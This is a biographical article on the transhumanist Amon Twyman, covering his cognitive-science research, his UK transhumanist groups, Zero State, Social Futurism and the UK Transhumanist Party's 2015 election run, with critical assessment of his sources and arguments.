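# Amon Twyman: A Biography of the Transhumanist Organiser and Writer

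## Education, psychological research and first transhumanist groups, to 2010

Amon Twyman (born 1972) is a cognitive scientist, musician and writer from Christchurch, New Zealand, who helped set up several transhumanist organisations in Britain. They include Zero State, an online community he founded in 2011, and the UK Transhumanist Party, which he led at its launch in 2015. He is of interest mainly for that later work, in which he tried to build a political movement, with members and policies, around ideas about improving human beings. Before that, he was a university researcher who sang in an industrial band and gave talks to a small London discussion group. Most accounts of those earlier years come from Twyman himself or people who worked with him, and they disagree on several dates.

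Transhumanism is the view that people can and should use technology to improve the human condition, including its biological limits. Most transhumanists hope for much longer lives, many also hope for greater intelligence, and some hope for a permanent rise in wellbeing. *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism* (Thomas, 2024), a critical study, describes a libertarian wing and a left-wing techno-progressive one. The libertarian wing, often associated with Silicon Valley, stresses the right of individuals to upgrade themselves, while the techno-progressive wing pays more attention to the effects on everyone else. Techno-progressives favour technological progress provided it is safe and people share its benefits fairly. According to a 2015 profile in VICE, Twyman has consistently held roughly that position.

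The technological singularity is a hypothesised period of change, usually driven by machine intelligence, so fast that nobody can foresee life beyond it. In 1993 the writer Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. London transhumanists based a group discussion on his prediction in September 2008, as announced in ExtroBritannia's *Nine key questions about the coming Technological Singularity* (2008). Twyman expects a singularity.

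### University training

The dates of Twyman's degrees come from the Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Amon Twyman*, the kind of profile that its subject usually supplies. It lists a BSc and an MSc with first-class honours in cognitive science, the study of the mind as an information-processing system, from the University of Canterbury in Christchurch. It gives only one year, 1996, for both degrees, presumably that of the MSc. He received a DPhil in the same subject from the University of Sussex in 2001. He then worked as a research psychologist at University College London (UCL), on conscious awareness in decision making and on artificial intelligence. A second profile, IAmTranshuman's *M. Amon Twyman*, describes him as having studied and worked at universities in New Zealand and England but names none of them, so it only loosely supports the account of his degrees.

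### The 2008 trust experiment

The UCL research is better documented, because some of it was published. In *Trust in motives, trust in competence* (2008), Twyman, Harvey and Harries asked why people follow some advice about danger and ignore the rest. They tested a model by the risk researchers Michael Siegrist, Timothy Earle and Heinz Gutscher, in which two kinds of trust lead people to cooperate with an advisor. Trust in competence is based on the advisor's record, and trust in motives depends on whether the advisor seems to share one's values. Earlier support for the model had come from questionnaires, which record what people say about their trust. Twyman and his co-authors also wanted to see how people acted on the advice.

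The participants were 152 UCL students with a median age of 19. Each student estimated the yearly risk of death from 32 activities, including horse riding, mining, travelling by bus and taking heroin. Before each estimate, the student saw two figures, one attributed to a government agency and the other to a consumer organisation. A computer had drawn both at random around the "actual" risk, with a standard deviation of 5% for the better advisor and 20% for the worse. The better advisor was the government agency for half the students and the consumer organisation for the other half. In the first 16 trials, students saw the right answer after each estimate, so they could learn which advisor to rely on. In the last 16, they had to apply what they had learned without seeing the answers.

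The experimenters varied shared values separately. Before the trials, each student agreed or disagreed with five statements, such as that money matters more than most things. The advisors appeared as photographs with a short text about their opinions. One advisor shared the student's view on all five statements, and the other took the opposite view on each. The photographs also varied in sex and age group, so that one advisor resembled the student physically and the other did not.

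The researchers measured revealed trust by how close a student's estimates in the last 16 trials were to each advisor's figures. To measure stated trust, they asked the students afterwards to rate both kinds of advisor five times on seven-point scales, and averaged the ratings. They converted both measures to scores between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means equal trust and a higher score means more trust in the better advisor.

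When the government agency was the better advisor, stated trust averaged 0.57 and revealed trust 0.61. When the consumer organisation was better, the averages were 0.55 and 0.58. All four averages were significantly above 0.5, so the students had learned from the advisors' records. They favoured the better advisor more strongly when that advisor shared their values (p < 0.01) and when the advisor resembled them in age and sex (p < 0.025). The effects did not interact. The model allows for people to forgive poor advice from someone whose motives they trust, but the experiment showed no sign of this.

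The more interesting result is that students distinguished good advice from bad more sharply in their estimates than in their ratings. Twyman and colleagues offer two explanations without choosing between them. People may trust advice intuitively and only partly understand how they do it, or the ratings may be a cruder measure, since there were only five, compared with 16 trials, and they relied on memory. Under either explanation, a questionnaire is a poor guide to whose advice people will follow.

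These are modest effects from an artificial task. Although one advisor was four times as erratic as the other, the highest average was only 0.61. The participants were students at one college, and a real agency is not much like an advisor with exactly five opinions that either all match the participant's or all oppose them. The correlations between stated trust and perceived shared values, 0.25 and 0.30, were also weaker than the 0.66 and 0.68 found in two earlier questionnaire studies about a nuclear waste agency. The wider range of hazards may account for the difference, according to the paper.

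The paper's first author is listed as Matt Twyman of the UCL psychology department. The evidence that he is Amon Twyman is circumstantial but strong, since the name, employer, period and subject all match. IAmTranshuman's *Amon Twyman* gives his full name as Mathew Amon Twyman. In *Extreme Simulation Scenarios*, estropico (2009) announced a talk by Amon Twyman, and the speaker's note described research at UCL on the role of conscious awareness in decision making, which is close to the paper's question about intuition and insight. A programme from Humanity+ UK (2011) lists Amon Zero as a UCL researcher in cognitive science and the founder of the band mentioned in the 2009 note. He has also used the names Amon Kalkin, Asterion Blackstar and Ámon Ásentír, which makes his work easy to miscount.

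### Becoming a transhumanist

Twyman has considered himself a transhumanist since 1994, according to IAmTranshuman. He would then have been about 22 and still in New Zealand. VICE traces his interest to essays on artificial intelligence by Hans Moravec, a roboticist who argued that human minds could one day move into machines, and to *Diaspora*, a Greg Egan novel in which most of humanity's descendants live as software. *Diaspora* came out in 1997, so it cannot have made him a transhumanist in 1994, but Moravec had been publishing on the subject since the 1980s. Most likely, Moravec came first, Egan confirmed an existing interest, and the short magazine profile combined the two. It is also possible that Twyman settled on 1994 in hindsight.

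The VICE profile dates Twyman's move to London to the 1990s, while IAmTranshuman puts his arrival in the UK in the early 2000s. His Sussex doctorate supports the earlier date for his move to Britain. He completed the DPhil in 2001, and the degree usually takes three years or more, so he would normally have been in England by about 1998. Sussex is on the south coast, however, so he may not have moved to London until he went to work at UCL.

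In London he began attending futurist meetings, and in 2004 he founded the techno-industrial band Xykogen under the name Amon Zero. He had earlier sung with a cyberpunk band, Arkam Asylum. He coined the word "xykogen" for any process that influences minds, according to livinglikemusic's *XYKOGEN* (2009). The full line-up formed in 2006, when the band released an EP, *Mutate and Survive*. The band later played at "futurepunk" events in London and at festivals including the Whitby Gothic Weekend. MusicBrainz, an online music database, gives the same founder and year, but its wording is so similar to livinglikemusic's that both texts probably come from the band's publicity. According to the 2009 speaker's note, he explored transhumanist themes through the band.

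### The UK Transhumanist Association

The meetings he attended were part of a small, informal scene. An organiser known as Estropico ran its main series, ExtroBritannia, which was part of the UK Transhumanist Association (UKTA) by February 2006, according to *ExtroBritannia's February event* (estropico, 2006). The events were free. Regulars met in a pub beforehand, and first-time visitors found them by looking for a particular book on the table, which was Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in February 2006 and Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* three years later. The Lecture List's *UK Transhumanist Association* records events from August 2006 to June 2010 on cryonics, nanotechnology, brain emulation, life extension and how to keep a superintelligent machine from killing everyone.

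In December 2014, Twyman recalled on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies his role in "co-founding the UK Transhumanist Association ten years ago", which points to about 2004. One of his two profiles on IAmTranshuman also lists the association among the groups he founded. According to the other, he "began his involvement" with it in the period from 2004, which could describe either a founder or someone who joined an existing group.

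Other people have claims to an earlier role in British transhumanism than Twyman's. David Wood, a smartphone engineer who became the group's meetings secretary in March 2008, was by his own account a latecomer. Wood (2015) notes that Estropico's events went back at least to 2003, a year before Twyman's date. The Live Forever Club's *Julian Snape* presents Snape, a technology consultant who later co-founded the Transhumanist Party UK, as one of the people who founded transhumanism in Britain in the late 1990s. The page is also a profile of an interested party and does not name the organisation he is supposed to have started.

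These accounts can be reconciled if the meetings began before the association existed. Enthusiasts would have been gathering in London by 2003 at the latest, perhaps since the late 1990s, and some of them, including Twyman, would have formally organised as the UKTA around 2004. He would then be a co-founder of the UKTA but not of the British movement. This is plausible, since no other account contradicts it, but it rests on his word because none of them names him as a founder.

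It is clearer that Wood kept the association going at the end of the decade. The Lecture List has only one event between October 2006 and March 2008. Wood's series then began with a meeting on the prospects for transhumanism in the UK. ExtroBritannia advertised a panel of Wood, Ben Zaiboc of the UKTA and Anders Sandberg, an Oxford neuroethics researcher. By his own count, Wood put on 10 events in 2008, 13 in 2009 and 11 in 2010. Notices from these years list Twyman as a speaker.

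The group's international counterpart, the World Transhumanist Association, which the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce had founded in 1998, renamed itself Humanity+, and the UKTA became Humanity+ UK. An announcement in Fight Aging!'s *Humanity+ UK 2010 Conference on April 24th* (2010) calls the group the UK chapter of Humanity+. Twyman later described the relationship between the two bodies as an open question, which suggests that "chapter" overstated the connection.

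### The talks of 2009 and 2010

On 11 July 2009 Twyman spoke to the UKTA at Birkbeck College on what he called extreme simulation scenarios, meaning the more radical thought experiments about artificial intelligence and virtual reality. Examples include the upload, a human mind copied into a computer, and utility fog, a cloud of microscopic robots that could link up to form solid objects on demand. According to estropico's announcement, Twyman held that people who assess such ideas tend to confuse four separate matters: how attractive the scenario is, how dangerous it is, whether the technology is credible, and whether it fits what they already believe. He proposed to separate these, explain the scenarios and their history, answer particular criticisms, and then consider how far the disagreement came from opposed worldviews rather than from evidence.

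This is recognisably a decision researcher's approach. The trust experiment had separated the effect of an advisor's record from that of shared values, and in the talk he asked transhumanists and their critics to separate evidence from sympathy in much the same way. The request is fair but awkward for his audience, since enthusiasts are as likely as sceptics to believe a scenario because they like it.

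Mackenzie, a BBC reporter who attended, described in *Where tech and philosophy collide* listeners who seemed to revel in the speculation. Twyman, explaining the group's philosophy to him afterwards, said that medicine already lets people live longer, healthier and mostly happier lives, particularly in the West, and that transhumanists take such trends and extend them. Gene therapy might correct inherited illness, and some people imagined using nanotechnology to change their bodies. This argument is weak, because a long rise in life expectancy is not evidence that any particular future technology will work. Mackenzie also reported the standard objection that the rich would get the enhancements and the poor would go without, along with Kurzweil's reply that technologies such as the mobile phone become cheap once they work well. In the quoted remarks, Twyman does not discuss who would benefit.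 The remarks are too brief to show that he had no view, but they give little hint of the social politics he would soon put at the centre of his work.

The association's largest event of the period was the Humanity+ UK conference at Conway Hall in London on 24 April 2010, where the speakers included Bostrom, Pearce, Sandberg and the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey. The programme in dw2blog's *registration is open humanity uk 2010* (2010), on Wood's blog, lists a half-hour afternoon talk by Twyman, "Augmented perception and Transhumanist Art", between Pearce and the designer Natasha Vita-More. The topic combined his two occupations, studying awareness and making electronic music. dw2blog's *practical magic* (2010) estimates that nearly 200 people came, a large crowd for a group with few regulars. One attendee, in a comment that Wood reprinted afterwards, listed Twyman's talk first among four favourites,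 though Wood had organised the event and was unlikely to reprint complaints.

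## Founding Zero State and Social Futurism, 2010 to 2014

Within about a year of the Conway Hall conference, Twyman went from giving talks to running his own movement, Zero State. It grew out of small groups that formed in late 2010 and officially started on 1 May 2011. Hank Pellissier, a writer on transhumanism, interviewed Twyman about it in 2012, when Twyman was calling himself Amon Kalkin. That interview and the group's own announcements are the main evidence for its first years. They are good evidence of what Twyman intended but much weaker evidence of what Zero State did.

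### A state without a territory

Twyman first imagined a "socially aware and action-oriented Futurist community" that would respect the arts as much as the sciences, according to a speaker's note in London Futurists' *Hangout on Air* (2014). By 2012 the plan had grown, and he told Pellissier that Zero State's one goal was to establish a "trans-national, virtual state" dedicated to mutual aid and global renewal. Members would stay where they lived and go out of their way to help one another get access to resources and freedoms. In time the network would act as a counterweight to governments, corporations and churches.

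His reasons were fairly gloomy. Futurists had once assumed that everyone would share equally in the benefits of technology, and he no longer expected that. He thought Zero State might not be able to change the world, or even one nation, but could still build a network of people with common values who supported each other.

In a later description, reproduced in P2P Foundation's *Zero State Community*, the group denied that it wanted to abolish existing states. Membership would be voluntary, and the virtual state's powers would be "strictly limited by jurisdiction", which presumably means it would give way to national law. On those terms, Zero State was more like a friendly society than a government. A friendly society is a club whose members pay in and support one another through illness.

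The work fell into four projects: philosophy, organisation, resources and media. The media project is the easiest to trace because it produced publications, including Bruere's *The Praxis* (2012). Its subtitle, "A Transcendent Theology of the Spiritual and Temporal", suggests how far the group's interests ranged beyond technology.

Twyman listed basic income, mesh networks and Bitcoin among its social projects. All three could replace something that people normally get from a state or a large company. In a mesh network, computers pass messages directly to one another, so no single provider can cut everyone off. Bitcoin is a digital currency that no central bank issues. A universal basic income is a regular payment to everyone, without a means test or a duty to work. Bitcoin and mesh networks already existed in 2012 and mostly needed users, but a basic income needs funding, and a voluntary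 community with no power to tax has no obvious source of it.

The eight Zero State Principles were supposed to hold the group together. They first appeared in May 2011, and a revised version followed a year later in *Zero State: Year Zero*, a book by Twyman, Bryce Lynch, Dirk Bruere and Max Rael. The book's foreword, apparently by Twyman, survives on the web page for Ásentír's *The Black Star*, a later book under another of Twyman's names. In it, he wanted the group to make every decision in the spirit of the principles and to use them to judge who or what could associate with it. He admitted that the 2011 version was rough and included some superficial points. By 2018 Twyman was calling them the Social Futurist Principles. The P2P Foundation's wiki has a text that uses the name "WAVE Principles", which may be the same document.

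A membership test is only useful if it keeps somebody out. Twyman was frank with Pellissier about whom he had in mind.

### Politics and the Consensus

Zero State was unlikely to welcome totalitarians, or anarcho-capitalists, who want markets to replace the state. Its views were collectivist in the sense that members should support each other and society should support individuals. It was liberal about personal conduct, and Twyman wanted to decriminalise acts with no identifiable victim. He opposed military adventurism, discrimination and economic libertarianism. He criticised capitalism heavily but objected only to its "radical, criminal excesses". He also wanted some meritocracy to balance direct democracy.

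Twyman preferred to call these ideas "Up-Wing" rather than left-wing. He borrowed the term from the futurist FM-2030, who thought the division between left and right was out of date, and he described political issues as a kind of engineering problem. Most readers would still place the list on the left, and he considered it compatible with both anarchism and social democracy. He also thought Zero State had earned its reputation for being much more political than transhumanists usually are.

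In a talk to an Oxford transhumanist group in February 2012, he had explained why it should be political. Hoskin (2012) announced the talk under Twyman's stage name in *Amon Zero; The future of Politics*. Twyman argued that futurists treat activism as incidental because they assume good outcomes will happen by themselves. He called this assumption "Inevitablism" and thought it potentially dangerous, presumably because people who believe it leave the work undone. He also promised to discuss some "sometimes unfortunate" precedents, including the Italian Futurists, whose party soon allied itself with Mussolini.

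The practical result was a political party, the Consensus. Wood (2012), in *More for us all, or more for them?*, introduced it to his readers a week before its launch. He had been reading *Why Nations Fail*, in which Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that countries stay poor when a small elite controls their institutions and siphons off the proceeds. Such elites often block new technology because it threatens their position. Wood thought his friend Twyman's movement was a response to the same problem, and he quoted Twyman's view that governments had become "virtually indistinguishable from the corporate interests" that gained most from the economic crisis.

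The launch was planned for the afternoon of 4 August 2012 at Birkbeck College, with free admission. In the announcement, Kalkin's *Introducing CONSENSUS*, Twyman presented a new British party that would seek support among futurists and other subcultures. He hoped that sister parties would soon form around the world, under a body called the Consensus of Democratic Futurist Parties. He proposed no policies beyond the eight principles and asked attendees to suggest issues and goals. He also described the party as the first of its kind, although he had spoken to an Oxford audience about the Italian Futurists six months earlier.

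In the passage that Wood quoted, Twyman said that votes "essentially don't matter", because people can pick a team but cannot change the rules of the game. A party could change the rules, but it would first have to win under the existing ones, which he had just dismissed as useless. He did not address this difficulty in his plan. Some members seem to have concluded that politics was the wrong route. Twyman told Pellissier that they would rather sidestep it and concentrate on technology, and that Zero State was pursuing both paths until something forced it to choose. He took some encouragement from Italy, where Giuseppe Vatinno, a member of the country's transhumanist association, had just entered parliament.

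### The Home Base proposal

A virtual state needs physical facilities for some services, such as cryonics, which involves freezing people after legal death in the hope that later medicine will revive them. Twyman argued that strict euthanasia laws prevent cryonics from being carried out under the best conditions. He therefore wanted a "Home Base", a country whose laws would allow facilities to offer such services to visitors and where only the staff would need to live.

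Twyman's objection to Britain was the cost of lobbying, not that the country was especially hostile. He argued that Britain, the United States and the larger European countries have such big, well-funded populations and settled political habits that lobbying for even a modest legal exception would be too expensive for a small movement. He thought the same money would go further in a small country, but the place also had to be stable and easy for outsiders to adjust to, which small countries often are not. His shortlist was almost entirely in the South Pacific. He named Kiribati and Vanuatu, along with Saint Kitts and Nevis in the Caribbean.

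New Zealand was the largest place he considered seriously. It had four million people in an area about the size of the UK, a stable currency and a secular, tolerant society, and some Zero State members already lived there. Its points system for immigration favoured skilled people, which he thought transhumanists typically were. He saw its distance from likely disasters in the Northern Hemisphere as a minor advantage. He admitted he was biased because he was born there.

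Even so, New Zealand was not at the top of his list, because gaining influence there would take far more effort than on a small island and its immigration standards were strict. Few transhumanists would want to settle on the islands, however, so a base there would be little more than a clinic. Any host might also come under pressure from countries that wanted to ban the technologies. Twyman expected the advantages to outweigh this, since nations that embrace new technology gain from it. When Pellissier asked whether he meant to create the first transhumanist nation, he said he would rather have a "Transhumanist Friendly" one.

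The reasoning about cost is sound as far as it goes, but the proposal is hard to reconcile with the rest of his politics. He complained that private interests had captured governments, yet he proposed that a foreign group seek "direct and significant political influence" over a country because it was small enough to sway, for the sake of procedures that few of its citizens had asked for. He did insist that the host country should benefit too, but lobbyists commonly say the same. He also argued that New Zealand lacked entrenched religious opposition, which is much harder to say of Kiribati or Vanuatu, where Christianity is a large part of public life. Most of Kiribati is also only a few metres above sea level, so bodies stored there for a century would be at risk of flooding.

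### Membership and the Munich meeting

By Twyman's own estimate in 2012, Zero State had a little under 200 registered members and about six times as many informal ones online. He said that Humanity+ UK, which had stopped keeping membership records, had drawn 200 people to a couple of meetings, and that London Futurists had around 500 members online, several dozen of whom usually came to meetings. He concluded that Zero State represented about half of the UK transhumanist community "in a very rough sense".

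He said in the same interview that about half of the members were in the United States. That leaves about 100 registered members for the rest of the world, and some of those in London must have belonged to the other groups too. He conceded that the comparison was not entirely fair. The figures suggest a respectable mailing list for a group just over a year old, with a much smaller core.

He also spoke of a meeting in Munich in May 2013 for 200 to 250 people, which was more than Zero State's registered membership. The group already held its annual meetings in the city, where it had friends in the German transhumanist group De:Trans. It is doubtful whether the larger meeting took place, since no report of it is easy to find. Pearltrees' *Transhumanism and Neo-Humanism*, a collection of saved links and so a weak source, preserves a notice for a "small, relatively private" event in London in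 December 2012. Twyman was to read from *When Comes The Hour*, a book about the movement's philosophy that he planned to publish on 1 May 2013.

### Social Futurism and the WAVE network

By then Zero State was becoming part of WAVE, as Twyman usually wrote it, a network that linked it to other bodies, including an Institute for Social Futurism. Nikola Danaylov, who runs a podcast about the singularity, interviewed Twyman in May 2013 about Zero State's history, its relation to libertarianism and anarchism, and the idea of a transhumanist micro-state. *Zero State Founder Amon Kalkin* (Danaylov, 2013) describes Zero State as a community affiliated with the Wave movement, whereas a year earlier it had been a movement in its own right. Although Zero State had few registered members, WAVE had several working groups, one of which dealt with information security for the affiliates and the safety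 of micronations and other small communities, and a research institute that was to analyse policy.

In a question to Twyman in 2012, Pellissier had called the philosophy "Kalkinism", but Twyman didn't use the word in his answer. In 2014 he was calling it Social Futurism, a combination of social justice with the use of technology to change society. He set out its policies that April in an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a techno-progressive think tank. He offered them as a "toolkit" that local groups could adapt, and claimed little originality for them. He hoped the name would let people refer to the whole collection in "two words rather than two thousand".

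The toolkit begins with method. Policies should have measurable goals, and Social Futurists should drop the ones that fail. Change should come in stages, because a sudden leap could destabilise society. Twyman applied this gradualism to Marxism in particular. He did not dispute Marx's analysis that owners keep part of the value workers produce, and he too wanted an economy that no longer depended on this. But he thought even a benign revolution would do too much damage if it came quickly.

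Twyman's proposed basic income would cover only essential needs. Savings from the welfare bureaucracy would pay for part of it, and the rest would come from a land value tax and a small tax on automation, charged for each human worker that a machine replaces. He argued that the automation tax would not discourage firms from automating as long as it was well below the cost of hiring a person. But the tax would also have to be less than the amount a firm saves by replacing the worker. If a worker costs £30,000 a year and a machine that does the same job costs £28,000, a tax of £3,000 is only a tenth of the wage, but it makes keeping the worker cheaper. Twyman half conceded the point when he added that encouraging automation was not his aim. It would also be hard to decide what counts as one replaced worker, since a program that saves everybody an hour a day replaces no one in particular.

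The banking proposal is more radical. Under fractional reserve banking, banks hold only part of their customers' deposits ready to pay out, so they can fail when too many people want their money at once. Twyman wanted them to hold all of it. He accepted that this would end easy credit, but thought the stability was worth it. He also argued that interest creates a debt which society can never repay. This argument is weaker, because banks spend much of the interest they receive and borrowers can earn it again.

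Companies would have to register with regulators answerable to the communities where they operate, and industries could no longer regulate themselves. Adults of sound mind could modify their own bodies if this posed no significant risk to others, and everyone would own their personal information.

The only part Twyman claimed as new was the "VDP State", short for virtual, distributed and parallel. A virtual state exists online, as Zero State was meant to. A distributed state is a chain of enclaves in different places. A parallel state shares the territory of an existing country and works alongside its government. A community could combine these forms or move from one to another, and nobody would have to join. Twyman extended the principle of subsidiarity, that the most local body able to handle a problem should handle it, down to the individual. Problems too large for any one community would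 go to specialised agencies such as the World Health Organization, with no world government. He admitted that enclaves would be hard to defend and that much of the idea was untested.

He left a gap between the old and new parts of the scheme. In the passage on basic income, he promised to explain under VDP States how far people could choose whether, how and to whom they pay tax, but the passage on VDP States does not mention tax. The scheme depends on the answer. If the owners of land and machines can join a state that does not tax them, there may be little money left to pay for the basic income. If they have to pay tax whichever state they join, their most important duty is compulsory even though membership is voluntary.

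Three months later the IEET published part of his chapter for the book *Anticipating 2025*. In *Convergent Risk, Social Futurism, and the Wave of Change*, Twyman (2014) argued that Social Futurism is revolutionary, first of all because it relies on radically transformative technology. He held that it has no potential without a cascade of inventions to "sweep away old institutions". That sounds very different from the toolkit's cautious stages. The two are compatible if technology removes the old institutions and policy eases the transition, but then planners have little control over the pace of change. "Convergent risk" was his term for separate global dangers, such as war and climate change, that grow together and make one another worse. He had already spoken to Pellissier of interdependent risks and of a decade that might be his generation's only chance to make a difference.

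### Libertarians and social justice

Zero State recruited from groups that were unlikely to agree about economics. Twyman courted Bitcoin users, privacy campaigners and hackerspaces (shared workshops for people who build their own technology), as well as grassroots social justice movements. Libertarian members fell out with those who put social justice first.

Both libertarians and advocates of social justice could find support in what Zero State offered. It promised libertarians a voluntary community, money outside government control and freedom over their own bodies. They could argue that new taxes and compulsory regulation would bring back the coercion that a virtual state was supposed to escape. Twyman himself made the case for social justice. He thought that a tiny minority of citizens was strangling society, and that technology would make a few people richer and everyone else worse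 off unless others organised against it. Freedom to opt out is also worth little to people who cannot afford the alternative. In 2012 he had tried to settle the matter by opposing economic libertarianism outright, but he kept promoting the tools that attracted libertarians.

After an energetic start, activity in Zero State declined. The quarrel probably contributed, and the number of separate projects that a small core of volunteers had taken on may have contributed too.

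## The IEET and the UK Transhumanist Party, 2014 to 2016

In November 2014, as Zero State became less active, the IEET, an established think tank, made Twyman an Affiliate Scholar. It announced the appointment in *New Affiliate Scholars* (2014), a notice by the philosopher John Messerly, the other new scholar. The notice describes Twyman as an activist and a philosopher, and its summary of his career closely resembles the profiles he supplied elsewhere.

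*Agile organisations for agile politics* (Wood, 2016) quotes the IEET's executive director, James Hughes, as saying that the nonprofit would stay nonpartisan and endorse no candidates, parties or bills. Twyman's use of its website was slightly at odds with that policy. His main articles on Social Futurism had appeared there before the appointment, but at least three of his posts in early 2015 were notices for a new political party. Publishing a notice is not the same as endorsing a party, but the free publicity was useful because the party had hardly any money. It is unclear when Twyman's affiliation with the IEET ended.

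### Setting up the party

The idea of a transhumanist party came from the United States, where the journalist and novelist Zoltan Istvan founded a Transhumanist Party in October 2014 and announced that he would run for president. British transhumanists were soon drafting a manifesto for the general election of May 2015, and they discussed it in an online meeting on 30 December. David Wood was the lead editor, and Twyman was one of at least 16 contributors.

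The draft, which appeared in IEET's *A transhumanist manifesto for the UK?* (2015), proposed moving a fifth of the public research money for specific diseases to research on ageing itself. To prepare for automation, it suggested repeating a Canadian guaranteed-income experiment from the 1970s in several places and for longer. It also called for faster approval of new treatments, digital tools for democracy, and substantial funding to manage the risks of artificial general intelligence and nanotechnology. When Motherboard, VICE's technology site, asked whether anybody would vote for this, Wood answered that many voters were dissatisfied with the level of political discussion and would support the policies on the economy, clean energy and technology.

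Wood recalled in *Cutting back, in order to move forward better* (2023), a post on his blog dw2, that about half a dozen enthusiasts created the party in January 2015. Twyman became leader and Wood treasurer. The Electoral Commission, which regulates British parties, did not register it until later that year, after the election.

Twyman was also secretary of Transhumanist Party Global, an international umbrella body. Its members were to be national parties, not individuals, but few of those parties existed in any ordinary sense. Twyman (2015), in *TP Moving Forward, February 2015*, described more than a dozen early-stage groups that were mainly on Facebook and that he had personally been supporting. He was about to close his own account because it took up too much time, and he warned that his posts would disappear with it, leaving some of the groups nearly empty. To start with, whoever had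 set up a country's Facebook group would represent that country. The post is good evidence of how small the movement was, because Twyman had reason to make it sound bigger.

Twyman scaled back his older projects to make room. The Institute for Social Futurism shrank to a working group inside Transhumanist Party Global. Zero State, whose Facebook group he had guided for four years, elected its own governing committee.

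The British party opened its membership in late March. Twyman (2015) wrote in *Transhumanist Party membership open* that members, rather than the leadership, would make policy. Anyone who was legally eligible and agreed with three principles could join. One committed the party to evidence and to technologies such as anti-ageing medicine. Another, "Bright Green", meant using high technology to reduce and even reverse environmental damage, and working to end unnecessary suffering, including in farming. The third combined wide personal freedom with a right to food, shelter, healthcare, education and transport, under the slogan "Nobody Deserted".

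### Platform and the 2015 election

The party had 26 members when it held its launch at Birkbeck College that month, VICE reported, and a few dozen people attended. Twyman told them that living forever was a poor way to win over voters, who worry about things that might affect them soon, such as losing their jobs or the state of the environment. This was a marked change of emphasis from the draft manifesto, which put longer life straight after its opening call for large technology projects.

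His own platform relied on technology to solve problems that technology had caused. Green energy would deal with climate change, and a universal basic income, paid through a blockchain (a shared digital ledger like the one Bitcoin uses), would support people who had lost their jobs to automation. In 2015 he forecast that automation would eliminate half of all jobs within 30 years. Employment has not fallen nearly that much so far, though the forecast runs to 2045. If elected to Parliament, he hoped to "circumvent" it with an online platform that would give people direct influence over decisions. He wanted the Transhumanist Party, which had 26 members, to be the last political party.

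Basic income was one thing he and Istvan agreed on. When a supporter at the launch objected to "libertarian mad dogs" representing transhumanism, Twyman said his own position centred on social justice and that he sometimes called himself a socialist. He played down the risk of a split because the movement had no electorate to fight over.

He planned to stand in Kingston, in south-west London. The party had hoped to field several candidates under its own name, but the Electoral Commission was still vetting it and money was short, so he decided to run as an independent. He did not expect to win, but saw the campaign as a chance to talk to people and send out leaflets, perhaps 20,000 if enough members joined in time.

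By 1 April he had withdrawn. Twyman (2015) wrote in *TPUK 2015 Election Announcement* that the party would do best with a single candidate who lived in a safe seat, where the same party always wins. He said voters there could choose a newcomer without worrying about wasting their vote, and were free to think about the "bigger picture". He attributed his own candidacy to "an unofficial public statement", although he had discussed it with a reporter himself.

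The new candidate was Alexander Karran, a founder member who had lived in Liverpool nearly all his life and had recently completed a doctorate in psychology there. He stood in Liverpool Walton on 7 May and came sixth of seven candidates, with 56 of 38,403 valid votes (0.1%), according to UK Parliament's *General election for the constituency of Liverpool, Walton on 7 May 2015*. Labour held the seat with 81.3%. Voters spoiled another 146 ballot papers.

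The result is evidence against the safe-seat theory, since hardly anyone used the freedom Twyman had described. It is a weaker test of transhumanism's appeal, because the party was weeks old and the Commission had not yet registered it. Karran therefore appeared as an independent, and voters who had not seen his campaign could not have known what he stood for.

### How a party could represent a divided movement

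Twyman set out the thinking behind the party in a chapter for *Anticipating Tomorrow's Politics*, a book published to coincide with the launch by Transpolitica, a think tank headed by Wood. In *Political Transhumanism and the Transhumanist Party*, Twyman acknowledged that transhumanists share only the basic idea of transhumanism and disagree about nearly everything else, including left-right politics, so any party would represent only part of the movement.

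He considered three ways to respond. Transhumanists could stay out of politics, but this would please opponents such as religious conservative lobbyists, who would remain involved. They could declare one version of transhumanism the only valid one, but a party that began by alienating most of its natural supporters would probably fail. Or they could try to combine the factions. Twyman preferred the third option, but he thought that balancing every group's wishes would end in deadlock and bland policy. He proposed that the party act boldly without waiting for everyone's approval, provided that any transhumanist could join and help shape its policy. In his view, those who stayed away and then complained would "only have themselves to blame".

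Letting anyone join is a reasonable answer to people who criticise a party without taking part in it, but it does less for a minority that joins and loses every vote. Peter Rothman, a transhumanist whom Motherboard consulted later that year, thought that a single party could not represent such varied opinions. The British party's own rules were a more immediate problem. In the chapter, Twyman promised not to exclude anyone whose beliefs were compatible with the shared idea and with the party's existence, but members had to agree with principles that included a right to housing, healthcare and transport. Libertarians who wanted radical life extension and no welfare state were transhumanists by Twyman's definition, but they could not honestly join.

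Twyman thought that 25 years of consistent and effective work might give the movement enough influence to bring about serious change. Under proportional representation, as in Germany, a small party can win seats fairly soon, but he thought a party could need 25 years to become even the third largest under first past the post, in which only the leading candidate in each constituency wins. He called campaigns in the United States and Russia "little more than publicity drives", though he considered publicity worth having.

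Because elections offered so little, he described three other routes to influence. Transhumanists could work through think tanks and the established parties, which would have to deal with new technology anyway. If opponents blocked them from things they had a right to pursue, perhaps for their own survival, they could set up their own systems of government and resources, essentially the Zero State plan again. Finally, technology might change society so quickly that the party's concerns became ordinary politics long before the 25 years were up, catching traditional politicians unprepared.

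Twyman expected think tanks and established parties to bring results in the short and medium term that the new party was very unlikely to achieve. He insisted the two approaches were complementary. But the party had only a few dozen members, and party business took up time they could have spent on the more promising approach.

### The singularity as a reason for politics

At the end of the chapter he took up an objection that many transhumanists would raise, that political work now seems pointless if a technological singularity is likely within 20 to 30 years and will change everything. He replied that a singularity may never come, and that whether it comes and whether it is good or bad may depend on what people do. If a good one is inevitable, "there will have been no harm in working toward it", and if it is not, neglecting politics would be a grave mistake. A bad singularity, he argued,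 might be worse than extinction. He compared the argument to Pascal's wager, in which it is prudent to believe in God because the possible gain is infinite and the loss from being wrong is small.

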